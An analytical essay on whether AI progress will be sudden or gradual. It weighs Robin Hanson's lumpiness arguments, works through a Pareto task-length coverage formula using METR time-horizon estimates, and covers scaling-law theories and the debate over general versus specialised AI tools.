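*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that true jumps are rare because most technologies combine many small innovations and still work, somewhat less well, if a few are missing. If people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well a little sooner. Guns improved gradually. Early ones were worse than crossbows, and the fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and more damaging than a crossbow but slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed, and although each was a new invention, the overall record shows no sudden break.

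According to the essay, jumps happen when partial success is physically impossible, as with the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, or when so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes the first. The essay explains powered flight mainly by the second condition, since very little of the world's research effort went into it and the Wright brothers solved wing shape, engine weight and control in a few years. The essay also cites an AI Impacts investigation of progress on many measures, which found that jumps usually occur where they would be expected from physics, such as when people switch to a different method of travel or communication.

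Both conditions are easier to recognise after a jump has happened. Many neglected problems stay unsolved, and before 1903 an observer could have thought flight was one of them. Forecasters can still check for both conditions. If thousands of well-funded researchers are working on a technology and weaker versions of it already sell, a jump from neglect is unlikely, though a hidden threshold is harder to rule out.

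### Locomotives, citations and the choice of records

Hanson bases his case that innovation is mostly smooth on broader evidence than his locomotive records. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that research on innovation finds a great many small advances and only a few large ones. He also said that citations are about equally concentrated in every academic field, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total.

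He cares about lumpiness because it makes a surprisingly early arrival much more likely, even when the average date is the same. Suppose a technology is two hundred years away on average. If it depends on one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent each year and nearly 10% over the next twenty years. If it instead needs four discoveries in a row, each taking fifty years on average, the chance of getting all four within twenty years is less than one in a thousand.

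This calculation assumes that none of the four discoveries has been made. If three have, the chance over twenty years is about 33%, so we also need to know how many remain. Hanson accepted this in 2019 and relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said agreed that human-level AI was not close. Evidence about past lumpiness can't show how many discoveries remain.

Citations are the weaker of Hanson's two main examples because a citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, not how much the paper improved anything. Glavackij and colleagues cite earlier research in which a minority of documents accounts for most of the economic value, and they warn that a highly cited paper does not necessarily become a valuable technology. If value is more concentrated than citations are, innovation is lumpier than Hanson's measure suggests.

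Locomotives are better evidence because speed and fuel efficiency are direct measures of performance. But the choice of record makes progress look smoother. A record of the best locomotive leaves out the change from horses to steam and later from trains to aircraft. The cost databases have the same bias. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if its unit stayed the same, and when a new technology replaces an old one, the database begins a new series. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in their forecast errors. That is good evidence that jumps are rare within an established technology, but it can't show how often a new technology starts far ahead of the old one.

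Collections of famous breakthroughs have the opposite bias. People remember the atomic bomb and the first aeroplane because they were sudden, but don't suggest sodium chlorate or the electric cooker as examples of discontinuous progress. To estimate how common jumps are, a researcher would have to choose the measures before looking at the data and define them by what a technology is used for rather than by the type of machine. For instance, the shortest time to carry a letter across the Atlantic is a single measure that covers sailing ships, steamships and aircraft. If the purpose is to send a message, the measure also includes the telegraph, which cut the time from about ten days to minutes.

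## How much work a given level of ability reaches

Records of speed and cost describe ability, but how much a gain in ability raises coverage depends on how working hours are split between easy and hard tasks.

### The coverage formula

Suppose that a model with ability h can do every task that takes a skilled person up to h hours, and no longer task. Its coverage c is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks no longer than h. If the hours follow a Pareto tail with index k above some length h₀, the share left undone is

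1 − c = u₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

where u₀ is the undone share when h equals h₀. Each doubling of h multiplies the undone share by 2^(−k), however large h already is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this formula for the tasks that make up AI research, as part of a model of whether that research could speed itself up.

If ability grows exponentially, so that h = h₀ e^(gt), the formula becomes

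1 − c = u₀ e^(−kgt)

and the undone share shrinks by the same proportion every year. The table shows how fast. Its last column uses a doubling time of 131 days, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured for the time horizons of models released since 2023.

| Tail index k | Share of the remaining work each doubling clears | Doublings to clear 99% of it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
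| 0.52 | 30% | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, METR's doubling time was 196 days, which would increase every figure in the last column by half.

With a thin tail the work would run out sooner. Suppose the undone share fell exponentially with task length, as e^(−h/m), where h is the longest task a model can do and m is the mean task length. A model that could already do tasks of mean length would then clear 99% of the remaining work in about 2.5 doublings of h, or eleven months. The first doubling would clear 63% of what remained, the second 86% and the third 98%. With a Pareto tail, every doubling clears the same proportion of what remains, so the last few per cent take much longer.

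A heavy tail delays coverage much more when ability grows slowly. Suppose a model's ability starts at four hours and grows linearly by four hours a year. To clear 99% of the remaining work, its ability must grow 34-fold if k is 1.31, which takes 33 years instead of 1.8. If k is 0.52, it must grow about 7,000-fold, which takes about 7,000 years. If ability stopped growing after three doublings, coverage would stop growing too, leaving 7% of the remaining work undone at k = 1.31 and 34% at k = 0.52.

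A heavy tail therefore produces a stall only if ability slows down too.

### An S-curve of solved tasks without a slowdown

The Pareto formula describes only the longer tasks. A log-logistic distribution covers short and long ones together:

1 − c = 1 / (1 + (h/m)^k)

Here m is the median, the length at which coverage is 50%. When h is much larger than m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the undone share is close to (h/m)^(−k). The distribution therefore has a heavy tail with index k.

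Now let ability grow exponentially and reach the median at time t₀, so that h = m e^(g(t − t₀)). Substituting this into the formula gives

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−kg(t − t₀)))

This is exactly the logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of k times g. If k is 1 and ability doubles every year, coverage rises as follows.

| Year | Ability relative to the median task | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
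| 0 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 89% |
| 7 | 16 | 94% |

The yearly gain peaks at 17 percentage points and has fallen to 5 by the last year, although ability doubled every time.

The ratio of solved to unsolved work, c/(1 − c), can be used to check whether ability is slowing. It equals (h/m)^k, so it grows exponentially for as long as ability does. Fisher and Pry used the same ratio for market shares. If ability stopped at four times the median, coverage would stay at 80% and the ratio at 4. If ability kept growing exponentially, the ratio would rise to 8 and then 16. The check fails near the top of a real test. If 3% of the test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 97% and the ratio can't exceed about 32.

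An exponential learning curve can also turn into a logistic one when examiners set an arbitrary error threshold and mark each attempt right or wrong, as Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*. He regards such S-curves as a product of the scale and recommends choosing better units.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

Whether k describes tasks or hours matters a lot, because weighting by hours lowers the index by one. Suppose the share of tasks longer than T hours falls as T^(−q). The number of tasks of around length T then falls as T^(−q−1), and since each takes about T hours, the hours they take up fall as T^(−q). The share of all hours spent on tasks longer than T therefore falls as T^(−(q−1)).

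If 1.31 were an index for the number of tasks, the index for hours of work would be 0.31. Each doubling of ability would then clear about 19% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Clearing 99% would take 21 doublings, or 7.7 years at METR's doubling time.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes a rough calculation, assuming that the share of tasks in some industry that take at least T hours is proportional to 1/T and that AI time horizons double every six months. The share of tasks AI can't do then halves every six months, so AI goes from doing half of the tasks to doing about 97% (31 in 32) in two years.

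An index of 1 when counting tasks becomes an index of zero when counting hours, so every doubling of task length contains the same amount of work. If the industry's tasks run from one hour to 1,000 hours, there are about ten doublings, each with a tenth of the hours. A model whose ability rises from 2 hours to 32 hours goes from half of the tasks to 97%, but only from 10% of the hours to 50%.

Coverage by hours then rises in a straight line, by about ten percentage points per doubling. Windows on Theory observes that automation over the past 80 years has been roughly linear, and that an exponential fall in the share of tasks left undone would break with that history. On these assumptions, exponential growth in ability produces linear automation. But with METR's doubling time, coverage would rise by about 28 points a year, while past automation moved by single-digit percentages. The post also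 warns that the calculation leaves out adoption, and it considers a much slower case in which AI automates 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If the horizon quadruples every year, ability alone would produce that pace only if k were about 0.07, so slow adoption is the likelier cause.

### What the evidence says about the tail index

Tadepalli estimates k from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, including 66 software actions that take less than a minute. He uses the 96 longer tasks for which METR timed skilled people and at least one person succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Three quarters of the 96 tasks take less than 1.3 hours.

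His estimator looks only at tasks longer than a threshold h₀, which he sets at four hours:

k = [ Σ x ln(x/h₀) / Σ x ]^(−1)

Here x is a task's length, and the sums run over the tasks above the threshold. The formula averages the logarithm of how far each task exceeds the threshold, then inverts the average, so longer tasks mean a lower index. The average weights each task by its length, so his 1.31 is already an index for hours and gives the 60% per doubling directly, without subtracting one. Weighting every task equally gives 1.74.

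He also applied the method to other thresholds and other data.

| Data | Threshold | Tasks above it | Index by count | Index by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 1 hour | 27 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| METR's suite | 2 hours | 19 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| METR's suite | 4 hours | 15 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| Open-source developers' issues | 4 hours | 21 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| GDPval | 8 hours | 330 | 1.34 | not available |

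The central estimate is based on 15 tasks. A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same index at every threshold, but here the index by hours more than doubles as the threshold rises from one hour to four. The indexes by count and by hours should also differ by one, but in METR's suite they differ by less than 0.5.

A likely reason is that the sample stops at 18.5 hours. Some of METR's research tasks had an eight-hour limit, and only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that METR estimates at eight hours or more have measured lengths. Tadepalli says this cuts off the tail, but his estimator treats the missing long tasks as if they did not exist, which pushes the index up.

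The effect could be very large. Suppose every doubling of task length between 4 and 18.5 hours contains the same amount of work, and the sample ends there. The true index by hours is then zero, but the average logarithm is half of ln(18.5/4), so the estimator gives 2/ln(18.5/4), which is 1.31. The version that counts tasks equally gives 1.73, almost exactly the 1.74 in the table. This match doesn't prove that the index is zero, but it does mean that these 15 tasks can't distinguish a tail that shrinks by 60% per doubling from one that doesn't shrink at all before the cut-off. A regression that Tadepalli ran as a check gives 1.29, but it uses the same tasks, so the cut-off affects it too.

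The alternative datasets also have problems. The developers' issues come from a METR study in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 issues from their own projects. This was real work, but METR asked for issues of at most two hours, so the dataset includes few longer ones and the estimate of 1.87 is probably too high.

GDPval is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with lengths that professionals reported and reviewers checked. It includes much longer tasks, up to 605 hours. GDPval's published summary allows only an index by count, which is 1.34. This is close to 1.31, but as Tadepalli says, the two are not directly comparable. If the tail is Pareto, the index by hours is 0.34. Each doubling would then clear 21% of the remaining work, and clearing 99% would take about seven years. This estimate also depends heavily on the longest task. If that task had taken 300 hours instead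 of 605, the index by count would be 1.6.

Tadepalli's range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87, therefore seems too high at both ends. The evidence fits values from slightly above zero to somewhat over one. His capability estimate is proportional to k, so a lower range for k would lower that estimate too.

All these estimates also rely on tasks that METR chose to test AI models, so the task lengths reflect what the designers needed and were able to time. More data of the same kind would not fix this problem. When METR enlarged the suite for its 2026 release, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which changed the distribution of task lengths in the suite but not in people's actual work. Tadepalli's sample also excludes tasks that every human tester failed, which may be the hardest of all, because they have no measured length.

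Task length also depends on how people divide their work. Windows on Theory suggests that people break large projects into pieces that fit a day, a week or a quarter, because they need sleep and have to share work with others. If so, a model that can do any quarter-long piece might be able to do projects of any length by doing the pieces in order. The tail would in effect end at three months. But someone also has to divide the project correctly and notice when an early piece was wrong, and it isn't clear that this is a short task.

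### When length is not the only difficulty

The coverage formula puts every task on one scale. Real tasks also differ in how clear the goal is, how much background they need and whether they require physical work. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as a lack of clear scope. The average task has 3.2 of these and none has more than eight, so the tasks include little of the messiness of ordinary work.

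Windows on Theory argues that messiness may shorten the time horizon by a constant factor. If a model that handles eight-hour tasks in tests can handle only one-hour tasks in an office, its office performance is three doublings behind, or about thirteen months at METR's pace. The tail index and the growth rate stay the same, so the forecast only needs to be moved later. Windows on Theory expresses confidence that messiness shortens the horizon, but uncertainty about whether the factor is constant. If the factor rises with task length, because long projects involve more people and more changes of plan, ability at real work grows more slowly than the tests suggest.

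Some work may not respond to longer horizons at all. Let b be the share of hours that require something the model lacks altogether, such as a body. Then

1 − c = b + (1 − b) u₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

If b is 30%, coverage levels off at 70% even if h keeps doubling. A forecaster could easily blame this plateau on the heavy tail, but further doublings keep reducing a tail, while only a different kind of progress, such as better robots, reduces b.

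The formula also assumes that a model always succeeds on tasks up to length h and always fails on longer ones, whereas METR's success rates decline gradually with task length, T. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 26 minutes. If its success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of T, those two points imply that its failure rate on short tasks is roughly proportional to (T/h)^0.83. Each doubling of h then removes about 44% of those failures.

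If k is above 0.83, failures on short tasks will eventually make up most of the undone work. The undone share then falls by 44% per doubling instead of 60%, and clearing 99% takes about eight doublings, or 2.9 years. Even Tadepalli's argument for a threshold suggests this kind of slowdown. He cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Under that model, doubling h halves the failure rate on short tasks, so in the long run the undone share cannot fall by more than half per doubling.

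Windows on Theory interprets METR's curve more optimistically, as showing a task length below which models succeed essentially every time. That length is hard to measure, because distinguishing a 99% success rate from 99.9% takes thousands of attempts. The disagreement also matters less if the tail is as heavy as the GDPval figures suggest, because long tasks then account for most of the work.

### Rare tasks and hard tasks

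A model can also fail at a task because its training data contains few similar examples. A lawyer in a small Swiss canton may need five minutes to answer a question about local inheritance rules. The question is easy by METR's measure, which is how long a task takes a person, but few documents discuss the subject, so a model may get it wrong. A year-long engineering project is hard by that measure, even if thousands of firms run similar ones.

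Rarity can explain a well-known regularity in machine learning. "Scaling laws" are findings that a model's error falls as a power law when developers give it more data, parameters or computing power. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, shows how such a law can arise from the data alone. His toy learner memorises every item it meets, answers correctly when the item comes up again, and fails on anything new. If item i appears with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

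E = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^n

Each term is the chance that item i comes up next and has never come up before.

Suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, a power law in which the i-th most common item appears in proportion to i^(−(α+1)). After n examples, the learner has probably met the items with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(α+1)). The items it hasn't met have a combined probability proportional to that number raised to the power −α. The error therefore falls as n^(−β), with

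β = α / (1 + α)

If α is 1, β is 0.5, and cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. If α is 0.1, β is 0.09, and the same cut takes a hundred billion times as much. The error falls exponentially when all items are equally common. A learner facing 1,000 such items has an error of 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000. With α = 1, the error is 2.8% after 1,000 examples, because common items are learned early, but still 0.9% after 10,000.

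Hutter confirmed the formula on artificial data and then tested it on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve fairly well, although the error eventually fell faster because a book contains a limited number of different words. He calls the model a totally unrealistic description of deep learning, mainly because it only memorises and never generalises to new cases.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar reasoning to skills. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either learns or doesn't. The network learns the most useful pieces first, and the frequencies with which all the pieces are used follow a Zipf distribution with exponent α + 1. Once the network has learned n pieces, its reducible error is proportional to n^(−α). If every piece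 takes up the same number of parameters, this error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −α. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1), as in Hutter's model.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. The input is a string of 100 bits plus a marker for the subtask, and the network must predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits, different for each subtask, is odd or even. With α set at 0.4, the most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The error on each subtask followed an S-curve, staying flat, dropping suddenly once the network or the dataset was large enough, and levelling off near zero. Although each subtask saturated, the average error over all 500 kept falling smoothly, roughly as the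 power laws predict.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. For six models of the Pythia family, Michaud and colleagues found that error fell with the number of parameters to the power −0.083, so each doubling in size cut error by between 5% and 6%. A seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. Prediction of most words improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They infer that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge at once. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because both gradual and sudden improvement would then fit it.

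They also grouped a model's predictions into apparent skills and found, tentatively, that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives the exponent of this power law as about 1.24 and finds a similar one for the frequencies of scholarly concepts. But in the theory, an exponent of 1.24 implies an α of 0.24, about three times the 0.083 in the error curve. With that α, each doubling in size would have cut the reducible error by 15%. *Predictable Confabulations* also reports exponents from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics, so one value of α is unlikely to describe all knowledge.

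Later work has both applied and questioned the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to predict what happens when developers run out of new text. Repeating the same text doesn't add rare skills that the text lacks, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) keeps the Zipf frequencies but replaces the memorised list with data built in layers, as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. This is closer to language, where learning one rule helps with many sentences.

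Power-law learning curves may not require Zipf frequencies. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites work in which they appeared without any power law in the data, for example when models learned random walks on a network. Novikov derives Hutter's relation between exponents in a general model of learning, but warns that three different mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape. A power-law learning curve is therefore consistent with a long list of rare skills, but is weak evidence that such a list exists.

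The arithmetic for rare skills is similar to that for long tasks. If skills follow a Zipf distribution and training data grow exponentially, the error also shrinks by a constant proportion each year. With α at 0.1 and data that double yearly, it shrinks by about 7% a year, which could easily be mistaken for a stall. But α is unrelated to the k for task lengths, and the remedies differ. A longer time horizon doesn't give a model rules it has never seen. Developers can add the canton's inheritance rules to the training data or let the model look them up, which improves its answers at once even if its time horizon stays the same.

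## Whether value lies in specific tools or in general ones

The coverage formula treats AI as a single tool that can do increasingly difficult tasks. Hanson doubts that AI will progress this way. He thinks most useful ability is spread across many tools, each good for a few purposes, and that minds are built the same way.

### Hanson's argument

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson says that specific things account for most of the total value, and the most general ones for relatively little, in what people learn at school and on the job, what firms learn that helps them compete, and what gives some nations an advantage over others. A baker uses arithmetic every day, as accountants and sailors do, but she also needs to know about ovens, flours, suppliers and her customers' habits.

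He then supposes that each innovation improves one tool by some percentage. A 10% gain adds $100,000 a year if the tool is worth a million dollars a year, but only $100 if it is worth a thousand. So if small tools hold most of the value, most progress will come in small amounts.

Hanson thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task. If so, a broadly able machine will also need a great many good modules, and no single discovery will supply them all. His blog post *Is The City-ularity Near?* compares minds to cities. A city works well when people get many interdependent details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one that suddenly outclasses all the others.

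Hanson illustrates the same idea with computer code. A program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. If a brain ran that program with all its parts working at once, those 100 lines would fill 90% of the brain's volume. A scientist could understand nearly all of the brain by volume and still know very little about how it copes with unusual situations. In 2019 he pointed out that computers had long had more raw computing power than a cockroach, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does to stay alive.

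Hanson suspects that people who disagree picture intelligence as something that the best academics have. They look at a mathematician like John von Neumann and assume he was better in about five deep ways, not in 100,000 small ones. If intelligence has only ten parts, each part is large and finding one is a big event. The belief in a coming breakthrough therefore depends on intelligence being simple, which Hanson sees little reason to believe.

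None of this implies that AI will stall. In *ai risk again* (March 2023), Hanson says that an economy dominated by AI will probably arrive within a few centuries and may double every few months. He rejects only the idea that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. He accepts that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation, but notes that these were the three biggest innovations in history and that large parts of the world grew together each time. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (April 2023), he calls technologies that broadly improve abilities "quite rare".

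*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the March post, asks what rule of inference allows Hanson to extend past trends in this way. The question is reasonable, because three exceptions show that broad innovations are rare but don't establish whether AI is the fourth.

Hanson also added a note to the March post responding to some people's claim that models trained to predict the next word would match human performance if they had enough data and hardware. He replied that this would not be enough for a sudden explosion, since the model would also have to be very good at designing and testing new system architectures. This defends his view about explosions, but it leaves open whether one model could become broadly capable, which his argument about tools makes unlikely.

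### What would change his mind

Hanson told AI Impacts that the most obvious evidence against his view would be single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers emphasized a system's architecture, or overall design, while good results seemed to come mostly from hard work on the details. He suggested experiments that vary the architecture and the effort spent on details separately. A better architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but changes little, whereas one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

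Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments close to the ones he described. Most of the innovations they tested made only a modest difference to how efficiently a model learns. The main exception was the switch from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the computing power used in training. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed most of it to this switch.

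That is a large lump by Hanson's standard, although it depends on extrapolating from small experiments to the largest models. But it did not put one project far ahead, because Google published the design in 2017 and other developers adopted it.

He also said that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence him. He recommended tracking the automation of American jobs with a government database in which people have rated about 800 occupations on a five-point scale. About 25 mundane job characteristics predicted half the variation in automation, and that relationship had hardly changed in twenty years. A tool that worked across many unrelated jobs should change which characteristics matter, so this is a good test of generality. It is a slow test, though, because it measures only what employers have adopted.

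### How concentrated the value of tools is

Hanson says that the values of tools follow a power law in which most tools have small values. That is true of any Pareto distribution. Whether these tools together hold most of the total value depends on the tail index *a*.

Suppose the share of tools worth more than v is (v/v₀)^(−a), where v₀ is the value of the least valuable tool. The top fraction p of tools are then those worth more than v₀ p^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution the average value above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, so the top tools are worth p^(−1/a) times as much, on average, as tools in general. Multiplying this by p gives their share of the total value:

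S = p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula works only if a is above 1, because otherwise the average is infinite. It also assumes an unlimited number of tools, including a few that are probably more valuable than any in a real collection. The table therefore also includes a collection of 10,000 tools, in which the i-th most valuable is worth i^(−1/a) times as much as the best.

| Tail index a | Top 1%, by the formula | Top 100 of 10,000 tools | Best single tool of 10,000 |
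|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 42% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |

If a is 2 or 3, Hanson is right that ordinary tools hold nearly all the value. If a is 1.1, about 210 tools out of 10,000 hold half of it, so a power law by itself doesn't support his conclusion. Nor does it support the opposite one, since even at 1.1 the best tool has only a fifteenth of the total. For one tool to hold half the value, a would have to be about 0.58.

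People who appeal to "heavy tails" should therefore say which tail they mean. A heavy tail in task difficulty (a low k) leaves much of the work out of reach of a tool with limited ability. A heavy tail in the value of tools (a low a) concentrates value in a few of them. The two can occur together, and then a few tools would do most of the work that tools can do, while people would still do the work that tools can't.

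The best data on the tail index, a, come from patents. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen, 2007) estimates an index of about 3 to 5 for patent citations, but only about 0.6 to 1 for the financial returns on patents. With an index of 4, the top 1% of patents would have 3% of the total. With an index below 1, the few best patents can outweigh all the others. Hanson's case for small innovations relies partly on citations, and these estimates suggest that citations greatly understate how concentrated the value is.

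Patents are not tools, though, and many valuable tools are unpatented. A patent's value also depends on how well it keeps competitors out. To estimate *a* directly for tools, economists would need a list of tools and their values, and both the list and the values depend on what they count as one tool.

Even a reliable estimate of *a* would not settle whether value lies mostly in general tools, because a very specific tool can also be valuable. A patented drug may earn billions of dollars a year while treating only one disease. A tool's value is roughly its number of uses multiplied by the average value of each use, and a low *a* could come from either factor. Power laws of value describe only how much tools are worth, so they don't provide the evidence about breadth of use that Hanson's argument depends on.

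### Minds as collections of modules

The most familiar evidence for a general mental ability is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common element *g*, or the general factor. Hanson explains this factor without any general module. Luke Muehlhauser's list of arguments for Hanson's side of the debate includes the claim that the factor arises because many distinct modules contribute to each task.

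Suppose a brain has 20 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses ten of them, chosen at random. Two tasks then share five modules on average. If a person's score on a task is the summed quality of the ten modules it uses, the scores on two tasks that share five modules have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who analysed only the scores would find a strong general factor.

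So *g* doesn't show that a general module exists. But in this example every module is fairly general, since it helps with half of all tasks, and improving one would bring small gains on all of those. Hanson's account works only if the modules are widely shared as well as numerous. If each task used ten modules out of 1,000, two tasks would share a tenth of a module on average, and the correlation would be only 0.01.

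Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from a comparison with chimpanzees, in his debate with Hanson and again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, which left little time for new machinery to evolve. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If broad ability required thousands of separately designed modules, such a small change in the brain should not have made such a large difference. He infers that improvements to general mental machinery can bring large returns in many areas at once.

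Hanson replies that the difference is mostly cultural. According to the research he relies on, a human who grew up without other people's accumulated knowledge would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Humans became able to pass on what they had learned, so each generation could add to it. To do this, they had to watch others closely, relate what they saw to their own bodies, and control their hands well enough to copy it, and language also helped. Chimpanzees fall a little short on these abilities, so a few modest improvements could have carried our ancestors past the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate across generations.

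This is a good explanation of how a small change in brains could lead to a Moon landing, but it also gives considerable support to the case for general tools. Hanson himself says one change was probably more fundamental than the others, since so many human peculiarities appeared in a short time. A few modest improvements then led, over many generations, to competence at nearly everything. They added access to a store of specific knowledge, and language models get access to much of that store when they train on text.

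Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds gives another reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a very large but easy improvement in that ability could go unmade for a long time. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should make such improvements earlier and in smaller steps. This argument makes a sudden jump less likely, but a single system could still gradually become very general.

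### General methods and general systems

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give machines a human understanding of the game. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Adding human knowledge helps at first, he says, but progress later stops until researchers replace that knowledge with search or learning on a larger scale.

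Sutton's essay is a short history without measurements, and he chose the cases. It is also about methods, and one method can produce many separate tools. Sutton could therefore be right about how to build AI even if Hanson was right that most of its value would lie in separate products.

A closer test is whether one trained system replaces several. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that systems trained end-to-end had beaten structured ones in vision and language and were starting to do so in robotics. Structured systems tend to come first because they need less computing power. Another critic quoted in the post added that if many services need similar faculties, combining them is more efficient.

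In translation, a general tool saves work because what it learns from one pair of languages is useful for others. A hundred languages make 9,900 ordered pairs, and a company that built a separate system for each would have hardly any examples to train many of them. In 2016 Google researchers trained a single model on several pairs and found that it could also translate, though less well, between languages it had never seen paired.

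Speech followed a few years later, in 2024, when OpenAI replaced the three models in its voice assistant with GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and sound. In the earlier assistant, one model transcribed the speech, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. The model that wrote the reply received only text, so it had no information about the speaker's tone or background noise. By OpenAI's figures, the average delay fell from 5.4 seconds, when GPT-4 wrote the replies, to about a third of a second.

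Hanson replied to Shah's argument in 2019 that even the best learning systems have a lot of structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need much more. He also compared the question to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main activities, and buy the rest. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to absorb everything, but most scholars now think smaller firms are more efficient unless there is a special reason for size. Hanson added that past shifts towards integration in particular kinds of system were weak evidence of any overall trend.

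The comparison with firms is useful because it shows when integration helps. The voice assistant had to coordinate its parts closely, since the reply depended on how the user spoke. A payroll program and a weather forecast need little coordination. But coordination matters less if the main advantage of a single model is that learning some tasks makes it better at others, and the theory of the firm has no close counterpart to that. So far, results in language and vision support Shah's view. Specialised systems still do better in some other areas. For example, Stockfish, a program that plays only chess, beats general language models at the game.

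Hanson could also accept the single model and say that it contains his modules. Michaud and colleagues' theory, in which a network acquires many separate pieces of knowledge one by one, fits his picture of intelligence as a large number of details. But in that theory one training run collects them all. Hanson objected in the interview that evolution took a long time to find the details, and that no easy learning algorithm will find them outside the environment in which they were useful. The range of tasks one model can do would then depend on how much of the world its training includes. Text contains many contracts and recipes, but much less about how to carry a tray through a crowded room.

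### Why "no free lunch" does not settle it

The "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, and some people think this mathematically rules out a general tool. David Wolpert first proved the result for learning, then published theorems for search and optimisation with William Macready in 1997.

Predicting the third bit in a sequence of zeros and ones from the first two shows why. There are eight possible three-bit sequences. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the second bit is right for four of them, and so is every other rule based on the first two bits, including one that always predicts a change. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule beats a coin toss. But if each bit matches the one before it 90% of the time, predicting a repeat is right 90% of the time and predicting a change only 10%.

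The theorems give every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. But the problems people care about come from one world and share its physics, languages and human habits, so a method that exploits those regularities can do well on a great many of them.

The theorems don't favour specific tools either. A box of specialised programs plus a rule for choosing among them is itself a method, so it also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. The same is true of a human expert. The theorems rule out a learner that succeeds without any assumptions about the world. How much real tasks have in common is an empirical question.

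Logic solvers are a real case in which no single method is best for every problem. They work on the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a long logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. A solver that finishes one formula in a second may take hours on another that a different solver finishes at once.

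Suppose solver A takes 1 second on half of the formulas and 1,000 seconds on the rest, while solver B does the reverse. Each averages about 500 seconds. A program that alternates between them finishes every formula in about 2 seconds, without any information about which solver suits which formula. With twenty solvers, alternating would take up to 20 seconds, so predicting the best one becomes worthwhile.

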